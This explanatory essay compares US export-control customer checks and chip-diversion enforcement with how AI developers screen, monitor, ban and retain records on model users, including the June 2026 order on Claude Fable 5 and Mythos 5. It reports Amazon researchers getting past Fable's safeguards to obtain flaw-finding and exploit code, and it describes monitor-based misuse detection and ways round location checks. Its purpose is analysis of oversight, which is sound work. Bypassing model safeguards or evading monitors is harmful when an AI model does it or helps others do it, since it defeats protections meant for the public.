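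BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its "Know Your Customer" guidance, explains when a seller must question a customer. A seller who sees no warning sign can generally rely on what the customer says. Once a sign appears, the seller must ask about it. If the customer has an innocent explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the seller should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. A seller who ships anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of the violation.

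Telling sales staff not to ask questions is no defence, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. One employee's knowledge can also count as the firm's, so a salesperson's private doubts can make the company liable even if its compliance department never heard about them.

BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Other warning signs include a customer who doesn't know how the product performs but wants it anyway, or a freight company named as the final destination. Some newer signs concern chips, such as a new customer that shares managers with a company on the Entity List.

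Two of the 29 signs on the published list currently have little effect. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends the one about a customer's owners until 10 January 2027. The other concerned help with training AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were subject to export control, and the government abolished that category of control in November 2026.

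Under the guidance, sellers do not have to investigate every customer, so a buyer with a plausible business and a consistent story may face no further questions. Smugglers can also read the list of warning signs.

### Visits before and after shipment

BIS can check the buyer's claims in person. In a pre-licence check, an officer visits before BIS decides on the licence, to establish whether the buyer is a genuine business and a plausible user of the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits after delivery to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as promised.

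BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. It carried out 1,786 of them after shipment and the other 54 before, which is roughly one pre-shipment check for every 565 licence applications. The annual report does not give the results.

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, in *Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026), gives results for 676 checks related to those two countries in fiscal years 2022 and 2023:

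| Rating | Meaning | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The user is complying | 544 | 80.5% |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of misuse, diversion or another violation | 38 | 5.6% |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | 94 | 13.9% |

These shares can't be used to estimate how much US technology is diverted. BIS staff try to choose risky shipments, which should raise the failure rate, but they had no consistent way of choosing. One staff member searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most of the staff the auditors interviewed did not know or use the agency's main guide to selecting targets.

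The unverified checks deserve as much attention as the unfavourable ones, because a company that has sent its goods to Russia has good reason to avoid a check. One company did not respond to BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the final recipient was supposed to be. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

The State Department runs similar checks on defence goods and has found more problems. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that more than a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2024 were unfavourable. The law firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* puts the 2025 share at just under a third. The two departments monitor different goods and choose their own cases, so the State Department's worse results do not show that weapons buyers are less honest.

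BIS visits very few buyers. A second report from the inspector general, *Enforcement Efforts to Combat China's Military-Civilian Fusion Strategy* (2026), counted 642 post-shipment checks for 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, or about one check for every 14,600 exports. Most of those exports were presumably harmless, so BIS must have checked a larger share of the sensitive ones.

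The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS's managers learned about the problem from the audit, because the agency's computer system could not alert them to overdue checks.

A failed check also does little good unless it affects the buyer's next order. After the 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus, BIS promptly put 26 parties on its internal watch list, which triggers closer scrutiny of licence applications. It took more than a year to add 23 others and never added 15. The auditors concluded that BIS has no real way to measure how well its checks improve compliance.

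### Approved customers

Checking every order separately is slow and wasteful when the buyer is a large factory that orders the same parts every month. Since 2007, BIS has therefore approved some foreign companies as Validated End-Users. A company applies for particular items and sites, and several US agencies examine its record, controls and willingness to accept visits. Once it is approved, suppliers can send it those items without a licence for each shipment.

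BIS extended the scheme to data centres in 2024. Approved data centres have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Approval is therefore more demanding than a single identity check, because data centres must keep accounting for the goods.

A company can lose Validated End-User status without misusing anything. In September 2025, BIS revoked such authorisations in China. It described the change as closing a loophole that had let chip-making equipment reach Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories there without licences. Those factories now need licences, and BIS controls their capacity and level of technology. The government no longer wanted them to expand or modernise freely.

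### How AI chips get past the checks

AI chips are hard to control because they are compact, valuable and useful for almost any kind of AI work. Nvidia, the leading designer, sells some directly to the companies that use them. Many others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and a great number of small resellers.

Diversion exploits this chain. As in a straw purchase, a company in a permitted country places an order that passes the checks, receives the machines and sends them on to a buyer who would have failed. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller planned to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but investigators may need help from foreign governments to see their records.

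In some alleged schemes, the order plainly did not fit the buyer's stated business. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against four people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors said they had bought hundreds of chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had never done any property deals.

The largest case involves people on the selling side. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One was a co-founder who sat on the board. Prosecutors allege that the scheme deceived inspectors by replacing servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant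 from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

If the allegations are true, an inspector could have counted the boxes, read the serial numbers and found nothing wrong. The case also exposes a weakness in the "Know Your Customer" guidance, which relies on the seller wanting to find out what the customer is doing.

BIS presents 2025 as a turning point in enforcement. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million. However, $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties came from a single case against Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design tools to parties on the Entity List. Penalties also cover only detected violations, so they do not show whether smuggling is rising or falling.

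A company that cannot buy the chips may still be able to rent time on them in another country. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this too. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

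The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, so data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, as exporters do. BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unusually high. This requirement has an exception for US-headquartered companies.

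### Ten ways to check on exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten checks that the government or industry could introduce within about a year. They rate how reliably each would detect a violation:

| What the method checks | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | On-site inspections; surprise return requests; signal delays | Fixed cameras; guided video tours | Shipping documents |
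| Who the customer is | None | Deeper customer checks; audits of those checks | None |
| What the chips are for | None | Audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply | Comparing the stated use with the customer's business |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than test results. Only methods for locating chips get the top rating. Whether a chip is in Malaysia is a physical fact, but a front company can invent a business to match whatever use it declares.

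In a surprise return request, BIS would name particular chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a place such as the nearest US embassy. If the owner had sold a tenth of the chips in a large data centre, a random request for 22 chips would have about a 90% chance of including at least one that the owner could not return. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace chips that fail.

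The signal-delay method measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a fast enough response shows that the chip is near the server. Smugglers could try to distort the timing or take over one of the servers, and the method works only after someone installs and connects the chip. But the method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers.

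They recommend combining the methods, for example by using signal delays for continuous monitoring and saving inspections for risky exports and suspicious results. Inspectors should check that machines work, not just read their labels. Because BIS has limited money and outdated technology, they would have exporters and BIS-accredited private auditors do much of the work. This would allow far more checks, but auditors might be reluctant to report exporters they depend on for business.

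### What carries over to model access

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that an exporter cannot take a chip back or control its use after shipping it. A company that rents out computing power can measure how much each customer uses and cut the customer off at any time. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can do the same, and can often read the requests as well. It may learn more about a user from an afternoon's logs than BIS learns about a buyer by sending someone abroad to check.

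Cutting off access would stop a training run that needs thousands of chips for months, but it cannot undo what the customer has already done. A user who has already obtained working attack code from a model no longer needs the account. The user keeps the code, as a buyer keeps an exported chip, but anyone can copy the code for free.

Most developers could not copy the visits. A developer with a million customers, making as many visits each year as BIS does, would need more than 540 years to visit everyone once. Most visits would also be pointless, because an officer can see whether a spark gap is inside a kidney-stone machine but cannot tell from a customer's office what somebody asked a model last month.

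Egan and Heim would set a threshold so that only customers using very large amounts of computing power face extra scrutiny. This makes sense for finding companies that train powerful models, but it works much less well for catching misuse of a finished model, which may take only a few requests. Avellar and Grunewald see a similar problem with chips, since some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing power.

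The rules about knowledge would transfer more easily. A developer could require its staff to ask about any warning sign and to refuse access if the customer can't explain it. It could also treat what any employee knows as known to the whole company. For example, a salesperson might hear that a customer plans to resell access, while the safety team sees only normal traffic from the account. The BIS audits suggest that the developer would also need to make sure that someone acts on the customer's answers and that a refused customer isn't approved on the next application.

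BIS's warning against cutting off the flow of information is harder to apply when a developer has agreed not to record a customer's requests. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want such an agreement, and a developer that accepts one is not necessarily trying to avoid bad news. But the developer gives up its main advantage over a chip exporter, a record of how the customer uses the product, so it should ask for other evidence in return, especially if the model has reduced safeguards.

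Site visits might be practical for the most permissive models. Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations, far fewer than the buyers BIS visits in a year. An auditor could compare the list of people with access against each organisation's staff and ask a few of them to show the projects they had used the model for, but could not confirm what every request was for. Staff and projects are harder to fake than a form, though the Super Micro indictment suggests that some people would try to fake them.

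## Rules on region, ownership and nationality for model access

Export controls often treat the buyer's country as a sign of risk. AI developers similarly refuse to serve customers in some countries, as well as companies controlled from those countries. In June 2026 the US government went further and restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality.

Location, ownership and nationality are separate facts about a customer. A Chinese engineer can live in Paris and work for an American bank. A developer needs different evidence for each.

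### Location

Anthropic lists the countries where people may use Claude, and China and Russia are not among them. A developer can estimate a user's location from the connection's network address, the phone number's country code and the payment card's billing address. Anthropic tells customers to make sure the billing address matches the card's country of origin. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, Anthropic also looks at signs such as the time zone on a user's computer.

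Network addresses, phone numbers and clock settings don't prove where someone is. A network address identifies the last machine to pass the traffic on, which may be in a different country from the user. People keep their phone numbers when they move, so someone who left Moscow for Berlin years ago may still have a Russian one. A clock set eight hours ahead of Greenwich fits Singapore and Perth as well as Beijing.

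Checking several signals of a user's location helps only if someone who fakes one might still be caught by another. It should catch a user in China who has an American card but gives a Chinese phone number, but it does little against a relay service, which supplies a foreign address, number and card together.

Anthropic may also ask for identity documents after someone uses Claude from an unsupported region, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

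### Ownership

A rule based only on location lets a Chinese company use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic tried to close this gap with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, which barred organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such regions.

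Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of where its offices are or what its staff want. It also worried that subsidiaries would use Claude to train competing models. This second concern is partly commercial, though Anthropic presented both as national security reasons.

Control of a company is harder to establish than percentage ownership. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a start-up in Berlin. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company only 36% of the start-up. But it can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the start-up's other shareholders, so the Beijing company controls both.

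ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and has said that global investors own about 60% of it. A test based only on majority ownership might therefore allow ByteDance itself, but a test based on headquarters or control would not.

To apply such a rule properly, a developer needs shareholder records for every company in the chain, and sometimes the agreements on who votes the shares. Many company registers, including Delaware's, do not list owners. Anthropic did not explain in its 2025 announcement how it finds out who owns a customer. It can investigate a large account, but investigating every small firm that signs up with a credit card would be expensive.

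In November 2026, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. The reports followed Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced on 8 October and in effect from 12 November. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the ban was not new and that the list of supported countries was identical to the one from May.

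According to Meduza's summary, the rules bar people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, those companies' employees wherever they are, and companies in which people or organisations from there hold a controlling stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) adds that the rules also bar companies headquartered in an unsupported region, and that Anthropic called the update a clarification.

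The rule about employees is probably the hardest to enforce. If a programmer in Berlin works remotely for a Moscow company but pays for Claude with a German card, Anthropic sees an ordinary German customer. It might learn about the employer from a work email address, or from the code the programmer asks Claude to fix.

### Nationality

The rules that Meduza describes do not bar anyone because of their nationality, so a Chinese citizen who lives in France and works for a French company should be able to use Claude.

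Some users nevertheless say they lost their accounts after showing Chinese passports. According to EconoTimes, one user passed a review on 31 October, faced a second on 12 November and then lost the account. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports, so Anthropic does not seem to ban every holder automatically. It may treat the passport as a sign that someone lives in China, or it may have had other evidence about the accounts it closed. By 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many people it had checked or banned.

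A passport is weak evidence of where someone lives, but a rule about nationality requires a passport or similar document. A passport proves only one nationality, though, and its holder may have another. It also may not show whether the holder has permanent residence in a different country, which matters under US export law.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces Bloomberg's report of the letter's text.

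The order covered foreign users inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. As written, it also covered Americans abroad, because it applied to every destination as well as to every foreign person.

Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone that night. Its identity checks covered only some users and did not require a passport.

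Business customers made the problem worse. Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a foreign employee might reach the models through a sales platform or an automated agent without logging in to Claude. An American firm would have had to find every tool that could call Fable and stop its foreign staff from using those tools.

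A narrower suspension might still have been possible. US employers record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work, so some could have confirmed which of their staff were eligible. These checks would have taken time, and Anthropic faced penalties from the first evening. Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that shutting off everyone may also have served a political purpose.

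### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, but it did not explain what had created the risk. The explanation came from other people. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. (The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* linked the order to a different bypass, which someone had posted on X on 10 June, but Anthropic's later account names the Amazon report.)

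*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, for the government's case. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after it refused. He said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

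Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. It argued that no company can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so recalling every model with such a weakness would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected to the process and wanted a clear and transparent law to govern it. At the time of the statement, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

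Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little of what Amazon had found.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's view in an open letter to Lutnick. But the tests covered only what the bypass had already produced, not whether someone could have extended the same method to unlock more of the underlying model's abilities, which would have been a much better reason for the order.

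### A user restriction in place of a failed task restriction

Fable 5 was open to the public because its safeguards were supposed to block dangerous cybersecurity work no matter who asked for it. When Amazon got past these safeguards, the government responded by restricting who could use the model.

Nationality was a poor match for the problem. A bypass works equally well for a Russian intelligence officer and an American criminal, but the order covered a Canadian hospital's security team and not the criminal. Restricting access by nationality makes more sense if the government mainly feared foreign intelligence services, but those services are well placed to use an account in an American's name.

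The eventual technical fix was another task restriction. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which affects users of every nationality.

### The deemed-export rule

Long before these models existed, US law treated some disclosures inside the country as exports. A company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. For example, if an American chip firm shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India.

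The rule does not cover people with US permanent residence (a green card), as BIS explains, or certain protected people such as refugees. For others, the company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, according to BIS's licensing guidelines. A company may therefore need a licence to show a design to a Chinese engineer but not to a British one.

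The June order kept the first limit and dropped the second. Lutnick's letter used the term "foreign person", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations define this term to exclude lawful residents. Green-card holders in the United States therefore seem to have been outside the order, although they lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic described the order as barring "any foreign national", which in ordinary English would include them.

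| User | Ordinary deemed-export rule | Order of 12 June | Anthropic's regional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card, in California | No licence | Apparently no licence | Allowed |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa, in California | Licence if the technology needs one for China | Licence | Allowed |
| British citizen on a work visa, in California | Licence if the technology needs one for Britain | Licence | Allowed |
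| US citizen living in Beijing | Does not apply, but ordinary export rules do | Licence | Barred |

(The last column assumes that the user does not work for a barred company.)

The first two people in the table may hold passports from the same country, so Anthropic would have needed proof of immigration status as well to apply the order correctly.

Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells an individual company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying specific customers, often in China. No previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

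It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export at all. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied on these opinions ever since. A Fable user receives answers but not the model's weights. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use of controlled technology under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

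The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, which is that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This could justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

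On 23 June a company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it went beyond the department's powers. The government withdrew the order a week later.

### From nationality to approved organisations

The first exemptions came on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter from Lutnick, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for listed organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick could change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable remained.

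Two weeks after barring foreigners, the government was relying on employers instead. A Chinese engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5, while a Canadian at an unapproved one still needed a licence. This was easier to administer because Anthropic only had to recognise about a hundred organisations. It also let the company's foreign researchers work on the models again. Rozenshtein had warned that controls on Anthropic's staff might shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

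On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

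In July the head of BIS told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order before it went out and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Some European lawmakers called America's power to shut off the models a "kill switch". Their countries had lost both models days before Lutnick travelled to France with President Trump for a summit of the G7, which includes several of America's closest allies.

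OpenAI faced a quieter version of the same pressure. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of "trusted partners", whose identities it had shared with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the administration approved customers one at a time. It reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. The criteria for approval were unclear.

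Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. That seems legally correct, since an executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government. But OpenAI was responding to a government that had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

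### China's draft rules and checks by cloud companies

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A user in Toronto could therefore keep sending questions to a model in China, whereas under the US order of 12 June, the same use of Fable counted as an export.

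A government can also control the computers that companies use to train and run models. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that US cloud companies identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government. They thought this would close gaps in export controls and warn officials about developers whose models were advancing quickly.

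In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. It would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on a separate order from his first term.

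BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips partly overlaps with Egan and Heim's proposal, but it is narrower because it applies based on where a customer or its parent company is located. A company with no links to China or the other countries the rule covers could rent just as much computing power without scrutiny under the rule.

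## Monitoring, bans and tracing after a user is admitted

Identity checks and rules on location, ownership and nationality screen people before they use the model. Knowing who holds an account becomes more useful once that person starts sending requests, because the developer can then link their conduct to a name.

Knowing a user's identity can help the developer make a ban last, link work spread over several accounts, and compare a suspicious request with the user's stated job. It can also make users worry about being traced. Most of this depends on the developer keeping records, which many large customers do not want.

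### Bans that last

A banned user can open another account, and may be back within minutes if that takes only an email address and a cheap phone number. If every new account needs a new verified person, the banned user has to find somebody else to pass verification.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new account costs an attacker $1 without an identity check and $100 if each account requires a new verified person. Replacing 100 banned accounts then costs $100 in the first case and $10,000 in the second. Someone trying to beat the filters for fun would give up long before spending $10,000. A gang expecting a $1 million ransom could afford it, but would also have to find 100 people willing to show their documents. The cost of replacement accounts does not affect an attacker who gets everything they need from the first one.

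The higher price also applies only if the developer recognises people it has banned. If a banned person can register again with the same passport and face but a new email address, the attacker can pay one person and keep reusing their identity. The developer therefore has to compare each applicant with everyone it has banned.

Banned users return quickly when new identities are easy to get. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform on consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. It had also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The Frontier Model Forum notes a similar problem with refusals, which may push malicious users to vary their methods and make misuse harder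 to detect. It suggests that monitoring could sometimes replace a refusal, but a developer that monitors instead of acting has to accept some risk in the meantime.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or the same people returning repeatedly, and the totals can't distinguish between these because they count accounts, not people. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans. Mistaken bans do more harm when they are lasting, because the person can't simply open another account.

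### Linking accounts

Someone with five accounts can use each one to request a different part of a project, so that no single account looks suspicious. To link such accounts, developers look for what they have in common. Anthropic connected the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek partly through shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. In another case, it traced a relay's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

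An attacker can weaken these clues by using separate cards and varying the timing. A verified identity links accounts more directly, because two accounts opened with the same passport probably belong to the same person, whatever network they use. But ten accounts in the names of ten hired people still look like ten users, so the developer has to compare cards and timing again.

Linked accounts may also have done nothing suspicious. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a group of Russia-based freelancers who had used Claude to build software for attack drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. Closing only the ninth would have let the group continue from the other eight. But if the accounts had been linked only because they shared an office network, people could have lost their accounts because of a stranger's project.

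### Comparing requests with stated work

A developer that asked applicants about their work can compare their later requests with what they said.

Anthropic found the virologists' platform partly through this kind of comparison. One of its classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to study mutations that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic then investigated further because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

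A false description can help too, because the user's requests may contradict it. Another user claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but had Claude draft a Chinese-language proposal for an anti-torpedo system that Anthropic believes was meant for China's navy.

A careful liar will describe themselves in a way that fits their requests. One Russia-based user worked in procurement and asked for price quotes, supplier lists and tender documents, as procurement managers do. Anthropic concluded that he was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers and hiding the goods' final destination. His job title would have made each request look more normal.

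Affiliation alone is weak evidence. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### The 2024 proposal for a separate biology service

A 2024 proposal already combined many of these measures to prevent bioterrorism. The developer would remove detailed biology, especially virology, from the main model's training data and offer a second model with that knowledge to people who needed it. Customers for the second model would show a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several AI monitors would check the requests and answers, and might also have access to a customer's earlier requests and stated reason for using the service. Experts would read the most suspicious exchanges, perhaps the top 1%. Anyone they caught seeking a biological weapon would be reported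 to the FBI and permanently banned. Attempts to get around the safeguards would also lead to a permanent ban.

Even weak monitors could catch an attacker who needs many answers. If the attacker needs 100 answers and the system has an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful request, the developer has a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker before the work is finished.

That result depends on the passport check. An attacker who could spread the 100 requests over 100 throwaway accounts would lose about five accounts and keep the answers from the other 95. Catching one request stops the attacker only if the developer can ban the person as well as the account.

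The calculation also assumes that the chance of being caught on each request is independent, but a disguise that fools the monitors once will probably fool them again. And it assumes that the attacker needs many answers. If ten are enough, the chance of catching the attacker falls to 40%, and if one is enough, it falls to 5%. The proposal acknowledged that a model might give dangerous help in 30 requests or fewer, but described this as less likely. It also estimated that if 200 attackers tried, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. To limit this risk, it suggested closing the service or tightening the checks once more than three FBI investigations were open.

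Developers now run systems that partly resemble the proposal. OpenAI has a separate life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic kept biology in its main model and added classifiers, which it relaxes for vetted researchers. Both companies check the applicant's institution for their biology programmes, whereas the proposal relied mainly on a passport. Bans also have to be less automatic than proposed. Fable's filters are deliberately set to block many harmless requests, so Anthropic could not sensibly ban everyone who triggers one.

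After reviewing five biology cases in 2026, Anthropic concluded that filters alone could not separate beneficial from harmful research, and that the most capable biology models required vetting users and keeping records. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells access through such a programme, but the cases support the conclusion. In two of them, the filters let through most of the work on toxins because it could equally have led to medicines.

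### Thirty days of records

A developer that discards each request as soon as it has answered can't look for patterns later. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. The attack is easy to recognize when the developer can see these requests together, but any one of them may look like an ordinary refused question.

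From 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore required requests and answers to be kept for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. The rule affected only organisations that previously had zero retention. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the records. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read them, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires it to be kept.

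Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets the same 30-day minimum for customers who use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the records stay with the cloud company.

Keeping records for thirty days would cover some of the cases Anthropic has described, such as one in which criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks. But an attacker could spread a project over three months, and unless something triggered a flag early on, the records of the first requests would be deleted before the project was finished.

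### Customers who want nothing stored

Many banks, hospitals and law firms objected to the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that a firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own clients and change its contracts. Some firms must also follow rules about who may see legal or medical material. Ansari argues that monitoring every request intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a model's training does.

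The 2024 proposal suggested telling customers to treat requests to powerful models as no more private than emails to a contractor. Large customers did not accept this, and Anthropic announced an alternative in September 2026. Willing (2026) described the alternative as a retreat after pushback from enterprises in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

Under the new system, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, locked with their own encryption keys. Automated monitors scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of hacking, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. They send any alert to the customer, whose staff investigate. The alerts contain no requests or answers, and neither Anthropic's employees nor the cloud company's can read the stored conversations. The system entered public beta in November, according to Pogorelec (2026),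 in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

OpenAI announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Willing describes it as monitoring that does not retain customers' requests and answers. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers can store the data on their own infrastructure. These accounts are consistent if Willing means that OpenAI itself does not retain the data.

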